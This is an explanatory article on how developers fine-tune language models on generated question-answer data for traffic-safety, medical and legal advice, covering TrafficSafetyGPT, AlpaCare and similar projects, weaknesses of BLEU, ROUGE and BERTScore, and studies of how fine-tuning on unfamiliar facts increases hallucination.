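# Generated question-answer training data and the risk of wrong advice in traffic, medicine and law

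## How a small labelled set becomes a specialist adviser

Most language models that answer questions about road safety, medicine or law are general-purpose models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on question-answer pairs from the field. People write or check some of these pairs, called hand-labelled pairs, usually working from an authoritative text such as a statute or a clinical guideline. Another language model, called the teacher model, writes the rest. These generated pairs, also known as synthetic data, often far outnumber the hand-labelled ones. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced most of the data that developers use to fine-tune legal models.

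The method is cheap and quick, and it produces a model that answers in the style of a professional. Because of how the training works, the teacher model's mistakes can also pass directly into the adviser.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. It also learns errors, because it is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

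A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested one such model, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on a benchmark of 119 language tasks. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8, mostly producing irrelevant, repetitive text and failing to stop. After fine-tuning on instructions with answers, the same model scored 39.9.

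Fine-tuning repeats the prediction exercise on a much smaller set, except that the model reads the question and the algorithm corrects only its predictions of the answer. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers start from a general model because pre-training a medical model from scratch would still require masses of non-medical text, at great expense and for little return. Before fine-tuning, some teams continue pre-training on raw text from the field, which, according to the paper, changes the content of a model's responses but not their style. Many also add a later stage that steers the model towards answers people prefer.

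### What the training loss rewards

The quantity that fine-tuning reduces is called the loss. For a question x and a training answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the training answer, given the question and the answer so far. This is the negative log-probability of the answer, or cross-entropy loss. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Bringing the total down means making the given answer more probable, token by token. The same loss appears in general projects such as Self-Instruct and in medical ones such as *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024).

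The formula is the same whether the answer is true or false. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, illustrates hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or has no basis) with a pair about the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out at each beat. The answer gives the normal range as 10% to 20%, but a healthy heart pumps out well over half. Suppose that a model already gives the correct figure a probability of 0.90 at that point in the sentence, and the wrong one 0.01. A correct training answer would add about 0.1 to the loss. The wrong one adds 4.6, and training then raises the score of the wrong figure and lowers the score of the right one. The more confident the model was in the right figure, the more strongly the false pair lowers its score. One pair changes the weights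 only a little, but a generated set can contain tens of thousands of pairs, and a teacher model that has a fact wrong can repeat the error in many of them.

### The generation recipe

Most later projects adapt Wang and colleagues' procedure. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. These tasks formed the seed set, the human-written examples used to prompt a model to generate more. In each round, a program drew eight instructions, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and prompted GPT-3 to add new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input, where the task needed one, and an answer for each new instruction.

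The team then filtered the new instructions, keeping only those whose wording stayed below a set level of overlap with every instruction already in the pool. Simple rules removed exact duplicates, instructions of unusual length, and inputs that had two different answers. The remaining instructions joined the pool for the next round. The process ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself.

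These filters compare strings of words and do not test whether an answer is correct. One author checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%.

Fine-tuning on this material still helped. The researchers think this is because most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly right, and so could guide a model in following instructions. Such examples are reasonable for a general assistant that has yet to learn what an answer looks like, but not for a medical adviser, because a patient who asks about a dose could get a well-formatted reply with the wrong number. In the team's follow-up tests, quality also mattered more than volume. Human ratings of the tuned model hardly rose beyond about 16,000 instructions, whereas having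 a stronger model rewrite all the answers gave a result 10% better.

The 54% figure comes from a 2020 model that had no instruction training and generated its own training data, so it should not serve as an estimate for current teacher models. Developers now also usually pick a teacher stronger than the model they are training. Many put an authoritative text in the prompt so that the teacher does not have to rely on what it learned in training, and some use another model to review the question-answer pairs.

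Developers also mix different kinds of training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained the Aloe models on a total of 1.8 billion tokens of curated public data and synthetic samples. In *LegalMidm*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a Korean legal model on general and legal examples in a ratio of seven to three, and found that a mixture gave better legal results on average than legal examples alone. TrafficSafetyGPT, a road-safety adviser, was built with similar methods.

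### The recipe in medicine

*AlpaCare* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to medicine. A clinician wrote 167 seed tasks that varied by topic, point of view (patient, student, researcher), type of task and difficulty from 1 to 5. In each run, GPT-4 received three of these tasks and wrote twelve new ones. About 52,000 tasks remained after an overlap filter like the one in Self-Instruct, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered them.

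The seeds were tasks without answers, so the clinician shaped only what the model would be asked. ChatGPT wrote every answer, and the training loss is computed only on the answers. The choice of model for each step was based on cost. Generating the tasks cost about $900 and the answers about $500, whereas answers from GPT-4 would have cost $15,000.

A clinician checked 50 of the answers and judged 49 correct. This is a good result, but the sample is small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%. Even at 2%, the set would contain around a thousand wrong answers. Other developers have since used the set, and *Me LLaMA* (2024) lists it among the training data for another medical model, alongside flash cards and patient questions.

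After training on the 52,000 pairs, AlpaCare had an average win rate of 53.6% against four reference models on patients' questions from a consultation website, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Alpaca, a general model built by the same kind of recipe on the same base, had 24.4%. On MedQA, a multiple-choice test drawn from medical exams, AlpaCare scored 35.5% and Alpaca 35.7%, and across five medical benchmarks the average rose by less than two points. The likely reason, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that a model gains the knowledge behind such scores mainly in pre-training. The medical pairs changed the way the model answered far more than its knowledge. The AlpaCare paper warns that the model's rate of correct answers is still low, and that licensed practitioners must validate its outputs before any practical use.

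*MedChat* (Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,080 entries from public tables that link symptoms to diseases, instead of the clinician's seed set. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters turned each entry into a dialogue between physician and patient, following guidelines on tone and question structure. The team then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version on these dialogues. This version is small enough to run inside a clinic with no internet connection. MedChat takes a patient's history for a physician to read, and its prompts bar it from diagnosing or recommending treatment, so it is more cautious than an adviser.

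Over four passes through the data, the model's loss fell from 2.45 to 0.23. If those are averages per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability it gave the teacher's next token rose from about 9% to about 79%. The loss on dialogues kept out of training stayed close to the training loss, but the same teacher had written those dialogues too. The losses therefore show that the model imitates its 70-billion-parameter teacher well, but they don't measure medical accuracy. Ruhland and colleagues say they have not yet measured medical correctness. One medical professional read 100 responses and found them coherent and suitable for history-taking.

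### The recipe in law

In law, a teacher model can write from a fixed text. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated question-answer pairs from German statutes without manual annotation and compared two methods. The plain method used a single prompt to request questions and answers about a passage. The graded method used separate requests for restatements of a clause, questions as a client would ask them, short scenarios, and problems that combine several sections.

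Section 857 of the German Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir, shows the difference. The plain prompt produced a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. In one of the graded pairs, a sole heir asks whether they must wait for court proceedings before getting access to a dead brother's belongings. The answer cites section 857 and advises that they need not wait. This pair is much more useful, but it goes further than its source. The teacher model inferred the part about court proceedings, which section 857 does not mention.

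A reviewing model kept 23,905 of the 31,777 graded pairs. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on the plain pairs and on the reviewed graded pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers to open questions about real legal documents. The model got 43.0% right before fine-tuning, 35.4% after training on the plain pairs, and 55.4% after training on the graded pairs. Training on generated data can therefore make a model less accurate. But the plain pairs were not reviewed, so the graded pairs' advantage could come from their more varied questions, the review, or both.

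The study's largest gain came from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, which rose from 36.8% to 76.4% on open questions about the Civil Code. The test covered sections that the team had kept out of training, so Gemma could not have learned those provisions directly from the training pairs. On multiple-choice questions about the same code, it gained 8 points. Part of the gain on open questions probably came from answering in the form the judge expected, much as with AlpaCare.

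### Why developers generate pairs, and what the alternatives offer

Expert time is the first constraint. For their Korean model, Jang and colleagues employed six law graduates, four people from the legal industry and two attorneys, who produced about 16,000 examples. The team says it added question-answer pairs that GPT-4o wrote from statutes because expert work was costly and limited in volume.

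Privacy is another reason to generate data. Real consultations contain sensitive records, so MedChat's developers used public symptom tables instead. Nazar warns that when a teacher model works from a small set of real records with many details per patient, an outsider may still be able to infer personal information from the output. Licensing can also matter. Bashir and colleagues avoided an existing German set of lay questions with expert answers because its compilers had copied it from a web forum.

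The scarcity of human examples is the weakest argument for generating training data, at least when the teacher model writes from memory. For rare diseases, underserved groups and many languages other than English, there may be few human examples to collect, while a teacher model can produce as many as a developer wants. But if people have written little about a subject, the teacher has also had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues expected the gains from their method to lean towards whatever was frequent in the pre-training text. Nazar adds that generated data can carry forward the biases of its source.

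Nazar's tutorial sorts datasets into three kinds. In the first, experts write everything by hand, which takes a lot of work but gives reliable data. In the second, a model writes everything, which saves work, but someone still has to check the facts. One such set contains 400,000 pairs based on hospital records, most of them from templates that GPT-3.5 reworded. In the third, experts write a seed set and a model expands it, as in AlpaCare. Nazar leans towards this mixed approach but concedes that nobody knows the best ratio of human to generated examples. Nazar also recommends recording each pair's source and the model that wrote it, so that a developer can find and replace the affected pairs when a guideline changes.

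The preference for mixing rests on plausible reasoning, but the tutorial reports no experiment that trains one model on each kind of dataset and compares the results. The mixed category also covers widely different amounts of human work. In LegalMidm, people with legal training worked on some 16,000 of the training examples. In AlpaCare, a clinician wrote 167 tasks and checked 50 answers, but wrote none of the answers in the training set.

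## TrafficSafetyGPT, a worked case

TrafficSafetyGPT is an early and fairly typical example of a model trained on generated question-answer data. In *TrafficSafetyGPT*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) describe how they turned LLaMA, Meta's general language model, into what they call a domain-specific expert in transportation safety. The base model was small and is long out of date, so its mistakes are poor evidence of what a current model knows. The paper is still useful because it includes training examples, scores and sample answers, and the good scores are hard to reconcile with the answers.

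### The training data

The hand-labelled pairs came mainly from two American reference works. The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, a federal guideline, lists the facts that police and state agencies should record about a crash. The Highway Safety Manual gives engineers methods for finding dangerous stretches of road and choosing treatments for them. The team turned this material into six kinds of questions: definitions, inclusions, exclusions, categories, examples and guidance. The question in one pair is what a van is, and the answer begins with a weight limit of 10,000 pounds. ChatGPT then wrote 2,000 more pairs, with hand-labelled ones in its prompt as examples.

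It is unclear how many pairs people labelled. Zheng and colleagues report 665 rows in one passage, 2,000 in a table (1,689 from the crash guideline and 311 from the manual), and about 1,000 in their account of the generation step. Some of these figures may be subsets of others (the 1,000 could be only the seed set), but the paper contains no explanation. ChatGPT wrote about half of the training data if people labelled 2,000 pairs, two-thirds if they labelled 1,000, and three-quarters if they labelled 665.

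The TrafficSafetyGPT paper doesn't mention any filtering or review of the question-answer pairs ChatGPT generated, although largely the same researchers had recommended such checks earlier that year. In *ChatGPT is on the Horizon*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 20 crash reports. Its answers matched the human ones for 18 reports when it extracted a fact, 16 when it classified severity, and 15 when it filled in missing information. They concluded that people or other models needed to validate its labels, and they listed hallucination among the risks.

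One of the printed training examples, on how to deal with collisions and emergencies, has a different problem. The answer puts personal safety first, recommends hazard lights and high-visibility clothing, and tells anyone who has an injury collision while driving for work to report it to the Gardai (the Irish police) and to their line manager. Neither American work is a likely source for that, and neither is written to advise drivers at the roadside. The pair probably comes from Irish guidance for people who drive for work, but the paper does not name such a source. The advice may be good in Ireland, but a model trained on it could give it to a driver in Florida.

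### Training and results

The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for three epochs, or passes through the data, and changed only the last two of its 32 layers. They reasoned that training every layer on so few examples could easily lead to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common. They also wanted to preserve LLaMA's general language ability and save computing time. At 16 pairs per update, three epochs of 4,000 pairs would take 750 updates. The team capped each example at 152 tokens, roughly 110 words, so longer ones would normally lose their endings.

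The paper does not describe a held-out test set, which would have shown whether the precaution against overfitting worked. It also does not give the number of test questions or report any rating by a traffic engineer. The test questions fall into the same six kinds as the training pairs, and some may have been training pairs.

Each cell in the table below gives ChatGPT's result first and TrafficSafetyGPT's second. All results except the word counts are on a scale of 0 to 100.

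| Kind of question | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore precision | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 7.38 / 36.04 | 40.54 / 80.66 | 84.74 / 96.75 | 74 / 37 |
| Inclusions | 2.39 / 32.75 | 38.33 / 81.47 | 96.35 / 98.07 | 81 / 42 |
| Exclusions | 4.56 / 31.64 | 29.93 / 78.31 | 96.79 / 98.11 | 90 / 47 |
| Categories | 1.79 / 30.47 | 26.03 / 77.49 | 96.85 / 98.21 | 91 / 51 |
| Examples | 2.03 / 30.90 | 32.50 / 80.39 | 96.77 / 98.10 | 101 / 46 |
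| Guidance | 3.92 / 33.24 | 28.39 / 75.39 | 96.77 / 98.19 | 123 / 50 |

In these figures, TrafficSafetyGPT, a small specialist model, beats ChatGPT on every measure. The results section names LLaMA as the comparison model, but the table lists ChatGPT. Without a score for LLaMA before fine-tuning, nobody can tell how much the training added.

The paper also prints four of TrafficSafetyGPT's answers. Asked "What is the consumer vehicle?", the model gave a list that includes a Nissan Leaf, some Chevrolets, an "Underwood Navigator" (the real Navigator is a Lincoln), "a parking lot Fuller hog" and a "bus vault" made of metal or plastic. The second answer sensibly defines a working vehicle as one designed mainly to carry property. The third defines a consumer vehicle as any vehicle that is not a working vehicle, and adds that its owner usually keeps it at home. Asked last whether a patrol is a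 working vehicle, the model answered that it is a "transport vehicle", a class that appears in neither definition.

Four answers are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the first is nonsense that any driver would notice, and the authors chose it as an example. The other three are more worrying from an adviser because they share the crash guideline's clipped, official tone, and a reader could easily mistake them for its contents.

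Zheng and colleagues write in the introduction that the tailored model assures output in line with ratified safety standards. But in their closing note on availability, they write that "the accuracy of responses generated by large language models cannot be assured" and that the model should not replace the advice of a professional engineer.

### What the scores measure

All three scores in the table compare a model's answer with a reference answer. BLEU, which began as a test of machine translation, counts how many of the answer's word sequences also occur in the reference. In its usual form it does this for sequences of one, two, three and four words, which gives four precisions p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

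BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

ROUGE comes from research on summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Each has a precision P (the share of the answer found in the reference) and a recall R (the share of the reference found in the answer). Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

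Suppose the reference answer is "Do not move an injured person unless there is danger of fire", and a model leaves out "not". A bystander who followed the model's answer would move an injured person when they should not. All 11 words of the answer occur in the 12-word reference, so precision is 1 and recall is 11/12, or 0.917. The ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.96, and ROUGE-L gives the same result. BLEU is lower because the omission breaks up some of the longer word sequences, but it is still about 0.84, or 84 on the table's scale, which is more than twice TrafficSafetyGPT's best BLEU score.

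A correct answer can score far lower. "Leave casualties where they lie, except if flames threaten them" gives nearly the same instruction as the reference but scores zero on ROUGE-1 because the two share no words.

BERTScore is meant to solve the paraphrase problem. A language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. The program then calculates precision by matching each token of the answer with the most similar token of the reference and averaging the similarities. It calculates recall by matching in the other direction. Synonyms now get credit, but opposites often do too, because words such as "left" and "right" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors. The scores also cluster near the top. In five of the six rows above, ChatGPT and TrafficSafetyGPT are less than two points apart.

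Zheng and colleagues point out that a correct paraphrase can get a low BLEU score, and that changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its score. They also note that ROUGE has a similar weakness and that BERTScore inherits the biases of BERT. They used these metrics anyway, as many researchers did in 2023, and added no other test of correctness.

Length also explains part of the gap, because ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long. Even an answer that contains the whole reference word for word has a precision of one half and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67 if it adds an equal amount of explanation. The table is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to write briefly and in the wording of its sources. Exact wording is useful for a definition from an official standard, though a search of the standard would supply it without the risk of an error like "bus vault". For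 guidance after a crash, a score for shared wording is nearly useless as a measure of safety.

### Who labels the newer traffic data

Model-written labels are still common in traffic research, but in several projects from 2025 and 2026 people check them. Liu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 36,196 short videos of crashes, near misses and violations for *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted labels for six attributes, such as weather, road type and accident type, and human reviewers verified each label. Where a video did not show enough, the reviewers marked the accident type as unknown instead of guessing at a driver's intent. GPT-4o described every clip, and people corrected the descriptions. The team built its multiple-choice questions from the verified attributes.

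A checker can verify driving rules against an official text. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) gave GPT-4o the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, and had it write 26,000 multiple-choice questions with explanations. People then compared the questions with the handbooks in several rounds and removed the ambiguous or inconsistent ones.

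The most carefully labelled set is also the smallest. In *An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions on Chinese traffic law with answers based on the statutes. Two annotators with legal training independently reviewed every item. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators changed the wording or citation format of 183 items but found no legal error that needed correcting. This is encouraging for answers written from a statute, though the set is small.

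Some teams still check generated data with a program alone. Siddig and Georges (2026), in *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, built 12,554 question-answer pairs from the German road traffic regulations. For each sentence of the regulations, two small language models wrote questions with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, so that other models could learn to tell them apart. A filter then checked length, traffic vocabulary, overlap in wording and leftover placeholders. About half of the pairs that passed have deliberately wrong answers, so the filter cannot detect a supposedly correct answer that misstates the law. Siddig and Georges acknowledge that filtering does not guarantee correctness and that no legal expert validated a held-out part of the data.

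### How the newer models are tested

Testing on held-out data is now normal. Liu and colleagues kept a third of their videos out of training and tested on 700 of them. They dropped BLEU because they considered it insensitive to meaning, but kept ROUGE as one of the scores for written descriptions. Their main measure is the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, identified the type of accident or violation correctly in 38.04% of cases before fine-tuning and 67.29% after. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

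That is a large gain, but the model still misjudges about a third of the events. Its average accuracy rose by only about two to four points on four sets of accident videos from another benchmark. Those averages include easier questions about the scene, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but the team's own test clearly gives the more favorable result.

The German study shows a similar drop. Siddig and Georges reserved ten whole paragraphs of the regulations for testing, so their models could not answer by recalling the relevant rule. On the generated test questions, their five best models gained between 0.30 and 0.52 on an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1. The largest gain by any model was 0.16 on real Austrian theory-test questions and 0.08 on Irish ones. Some of the difference arises because Austrian and Irish rules differ from German ones. Siddig and Georges also warn that the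 same models generated the training and the test pairs, so the larger gains are not evidence of performance on real exams.

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised some models' accuracy but lowered their word-overlap scores. With handbook passages in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 64.19% to 82.82%, while the BLEU score of its explanations fell from 0.31 to 0.19 and the ROUGE-L score from 0.40 to 0.36. Phi-3.5-mini showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect overfitting. The models may have learned to pick the right option while explaining it less well, which would matter in an adviser, or they may have given sound explanations in different words. Someone would have to read the explanations to find out, because the overlap scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

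The models were also weaker on numerical limits than their overall scores suggested. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B got 87.62% of all questions right, but only 72.73% of those on speed and distance limits. GPT-4o, which had written the questions, scored 91.96% overall and 76.72% on limits. When the team replaced the wrong options with more plausible ones in a set of 1,249 difficult questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 78.91%. These models are old, and a current one would probably do better. The method is still worth copying, because a wrong speed limit in a fluent answer barely lowers a word-overlap score.

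Most of these questions involve only one rule, but real traffic situations often involve several at once. *DriveCombo* (2026) therefore tests models at five levels, from a single rule to conflicting rules.

A test can be poor even when its reference answers are good. Li and colleagues had reference answers approved by legally trained reviewers, but none of their four measures compares the system's answers with them. The measures cover whether the system found the right provisions and whether its answer was relevant and supported by what it found. GLM-4-Flash both wrote and graded the system's answers.

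Expert evaluations remain rare and small. The Florida laboratory behind TrafficSafetyGPT later ran one, reported in *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety* (Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs that ChatGPT-4 had extracted from 226 published studies, then used the model to identify the causes of real crashes. Six traffic-safety researchers each rated six crashes and accepted the model's stated cause in 32 of 36 ratings (88.89%).

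The raters judged whether a cause was reasonable, not whether it was true, since nobody had established the true causes. The task was also easier than it looks, because the crash record given to the model already showed whether speeding, aggressive driving or alcohol was involved. In one printed example, the record listed speeding and aggressive driving, and the model named both as the cause. Its explanation also mentioned sudden braking and lane changes without signalling, but none of the listed input fields records either. An expert can find an explanation like that reasonable even if some of its details are invented.

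The laboratory's most recent system does not use fine-tuning. Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, studied 115 Florida intersections with fatal or serious crashes. For each new site, a program retrieves similar sites and the safety measures chosen for them, and a language model selects from those measures. The program deletes any suggestion that does not closely match an entry on the permitted list, so it would delete a bus vault. The measures come from two official American sources, which an engineer can look up. At one junction, drivers turning left on a flashing yellow arrow had repeatedly pulled out in front of oncoming traffic. The team chose a separate green phase for the turn, which the source associates with 76% fewer left-turn crashes.

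On average, 82% of the system's recommendations matched the list for the site, and they covered 85% of the measures on that list. But the researchers compiled the lists themselves, with GPT-5.5 helping to interpret the crash reports, so the scores measure agreement with their judgement. They did not test whether the recommended measures would prevent crashes at these sites.

Giving a model a source along with the question also helps with the problem in the Gardai example. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tests models on driving questions from China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small model that reads images and text, answered 42.2% correctly. Prompting the model to reason first raised its score only to 43.2%, but giving it the local rule raised the score to 57.1%.

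## How fine-tuning causes hallucination

A model fine-tuned to give advice can give wrong answers even when every answer in its training data is right. In several experiments since 2024, models fine-tuned on facts that were new to them started to give wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly. Repeating a wrong training answer is a different problem, but many papers call both hallucination.

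### What counts as a hallucination

The broadest definition of hallucination covers any incorrect or nonsensical text that a model generates. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that this groups persistent errors, such as repeating a myth or an outdated figure from the training data, with plausible inventions that vary at random.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from falsehood. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the material in the prompt. In one example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that was false, but it was not a hallucination because it matched the training data. In another, the prompt contains a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place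 according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is where they really took place, but this is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrowest definition of hallucination, which is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

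The same answer can be a hallucination under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a fine-tuned model tells a driver in Florida to report a crash to the Gardai, Ireland's police, as one of TrafficSafetyGPT's training answers does. The advice is wrong for that driver, so it is a hallucination in the broad sense. Under Bang and colleagues' definition it is not, because the training data support it, although it arguably conflicts with the prompt if the driver mentioned Florida. Under Kaplan and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the model named the right authority before fine-tuning.

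Or suppose the adviser gives 10% to 20% as the normal ejection fraction because a training answer gave that range. The broad definition counts this as a hallucination because it is false. Bang and colleagues would not, since they exclude any answer that some part of the training data supports. Kaplan and colleagues would count it if the model used to give the right range.

Bang and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply, because few people outside a laboratory can search a model's training data. Their benchmark checks answers against Wikipedia, on the assumption that the training data include it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this an approximation that remains imperfect for long answers.

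Developers mostly need to know what to repair, which depends on the type of error. If a model inherited an error from a wrong training answer, someone has to correct the question-answer pair and retrain the model. Outdated advice needs a newer source, and the Irish advice needs a label that says where it applies. These repairs don't help when a model produces a falsehood that wasn't in its training data. Researchers study that kind of error on its own by fine-tuning models on correct answers only.

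### Facts the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question had one short answer, which the model had to give from memory.

The team first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question using ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

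| Category | Test | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
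| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could not have learned their answers during fine-tuning. A lower test score therefore meant the model was making worse use of what it had learned in pre-training.

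The harm depended on how long training lasted. The model learned the known pairs quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a development set, a separate set of questions used to decide when to stop, peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. At that point the model had learned few of the Unknown pairs, and removing all the Unknown pairs from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned every pair, and its test accuracy had fallen, with larger falls when the training set contained more Unknown pairs.

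Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line equation to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known pairs that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same share for Unknown pairs. If a training set is half known and half Unknown, and the model has learned only the known half, K is 0.5 and U is 0, so the equation gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If the model then learns the Unknown half, the equation subtracts 4.15 and gives 36.4%.

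Measured accuracy for such a set was 43.0% at the early stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The equation predicts the size of this drop almost exactly, but its predictions for both accuracies are more than two percentage points too low. It accounts for 86% of the variation across the team's runs.

Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training. On these the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so learning the Unknown half of the same set would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. For example, learning where some unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming founders.

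Some losses were larger than these averages. When the team trained on Unknown facts alone, accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. The model had reliably answered those questions correctly before fine-tuning.

The study used one model, which is now old, and counted its short answers as correct only if they matched the reference exactly. Later work has reproduced the main result on other models.

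### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. Without the Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

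Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had answered correctly only some of the time before fine-tuning. On held-out facts of this kind, called MaybeKnown, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

The paper considers three explanations. The behavioural explanation is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, so it learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The capacity explanation is that new facts compete with old ones for limited space. The interference explanation is that the model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so learning about one disrupts what it has stored about the others.

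To separate these, the team made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4, however many it learned.

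Only the interference account predicts the difference in loss between the two kinds of label. The capacity account predicts a loss that grows with the number of facts, regardless of the places' names. The behavioural account predicts similar losses for both kinds of label, because both train the model equally often to answer questions about facts it has not learned.

The researchers then blended the two kinds of label. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each kind and its representation of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

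| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| Name-like, one piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like, two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which a vector k represents each subject (Milan) and a vector u represents each answer (Italy). The model gives the answer with the highest score for that subject. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

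η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names overlap. Learning the same fact about Loc_fcfb46ee barely affects Milan. One small push does no harm, but thousands add up, and the answer for Milan changes once another country overtakes Italy. The theory predicts which facts are most at risk. It does not predict how many the model will lose.

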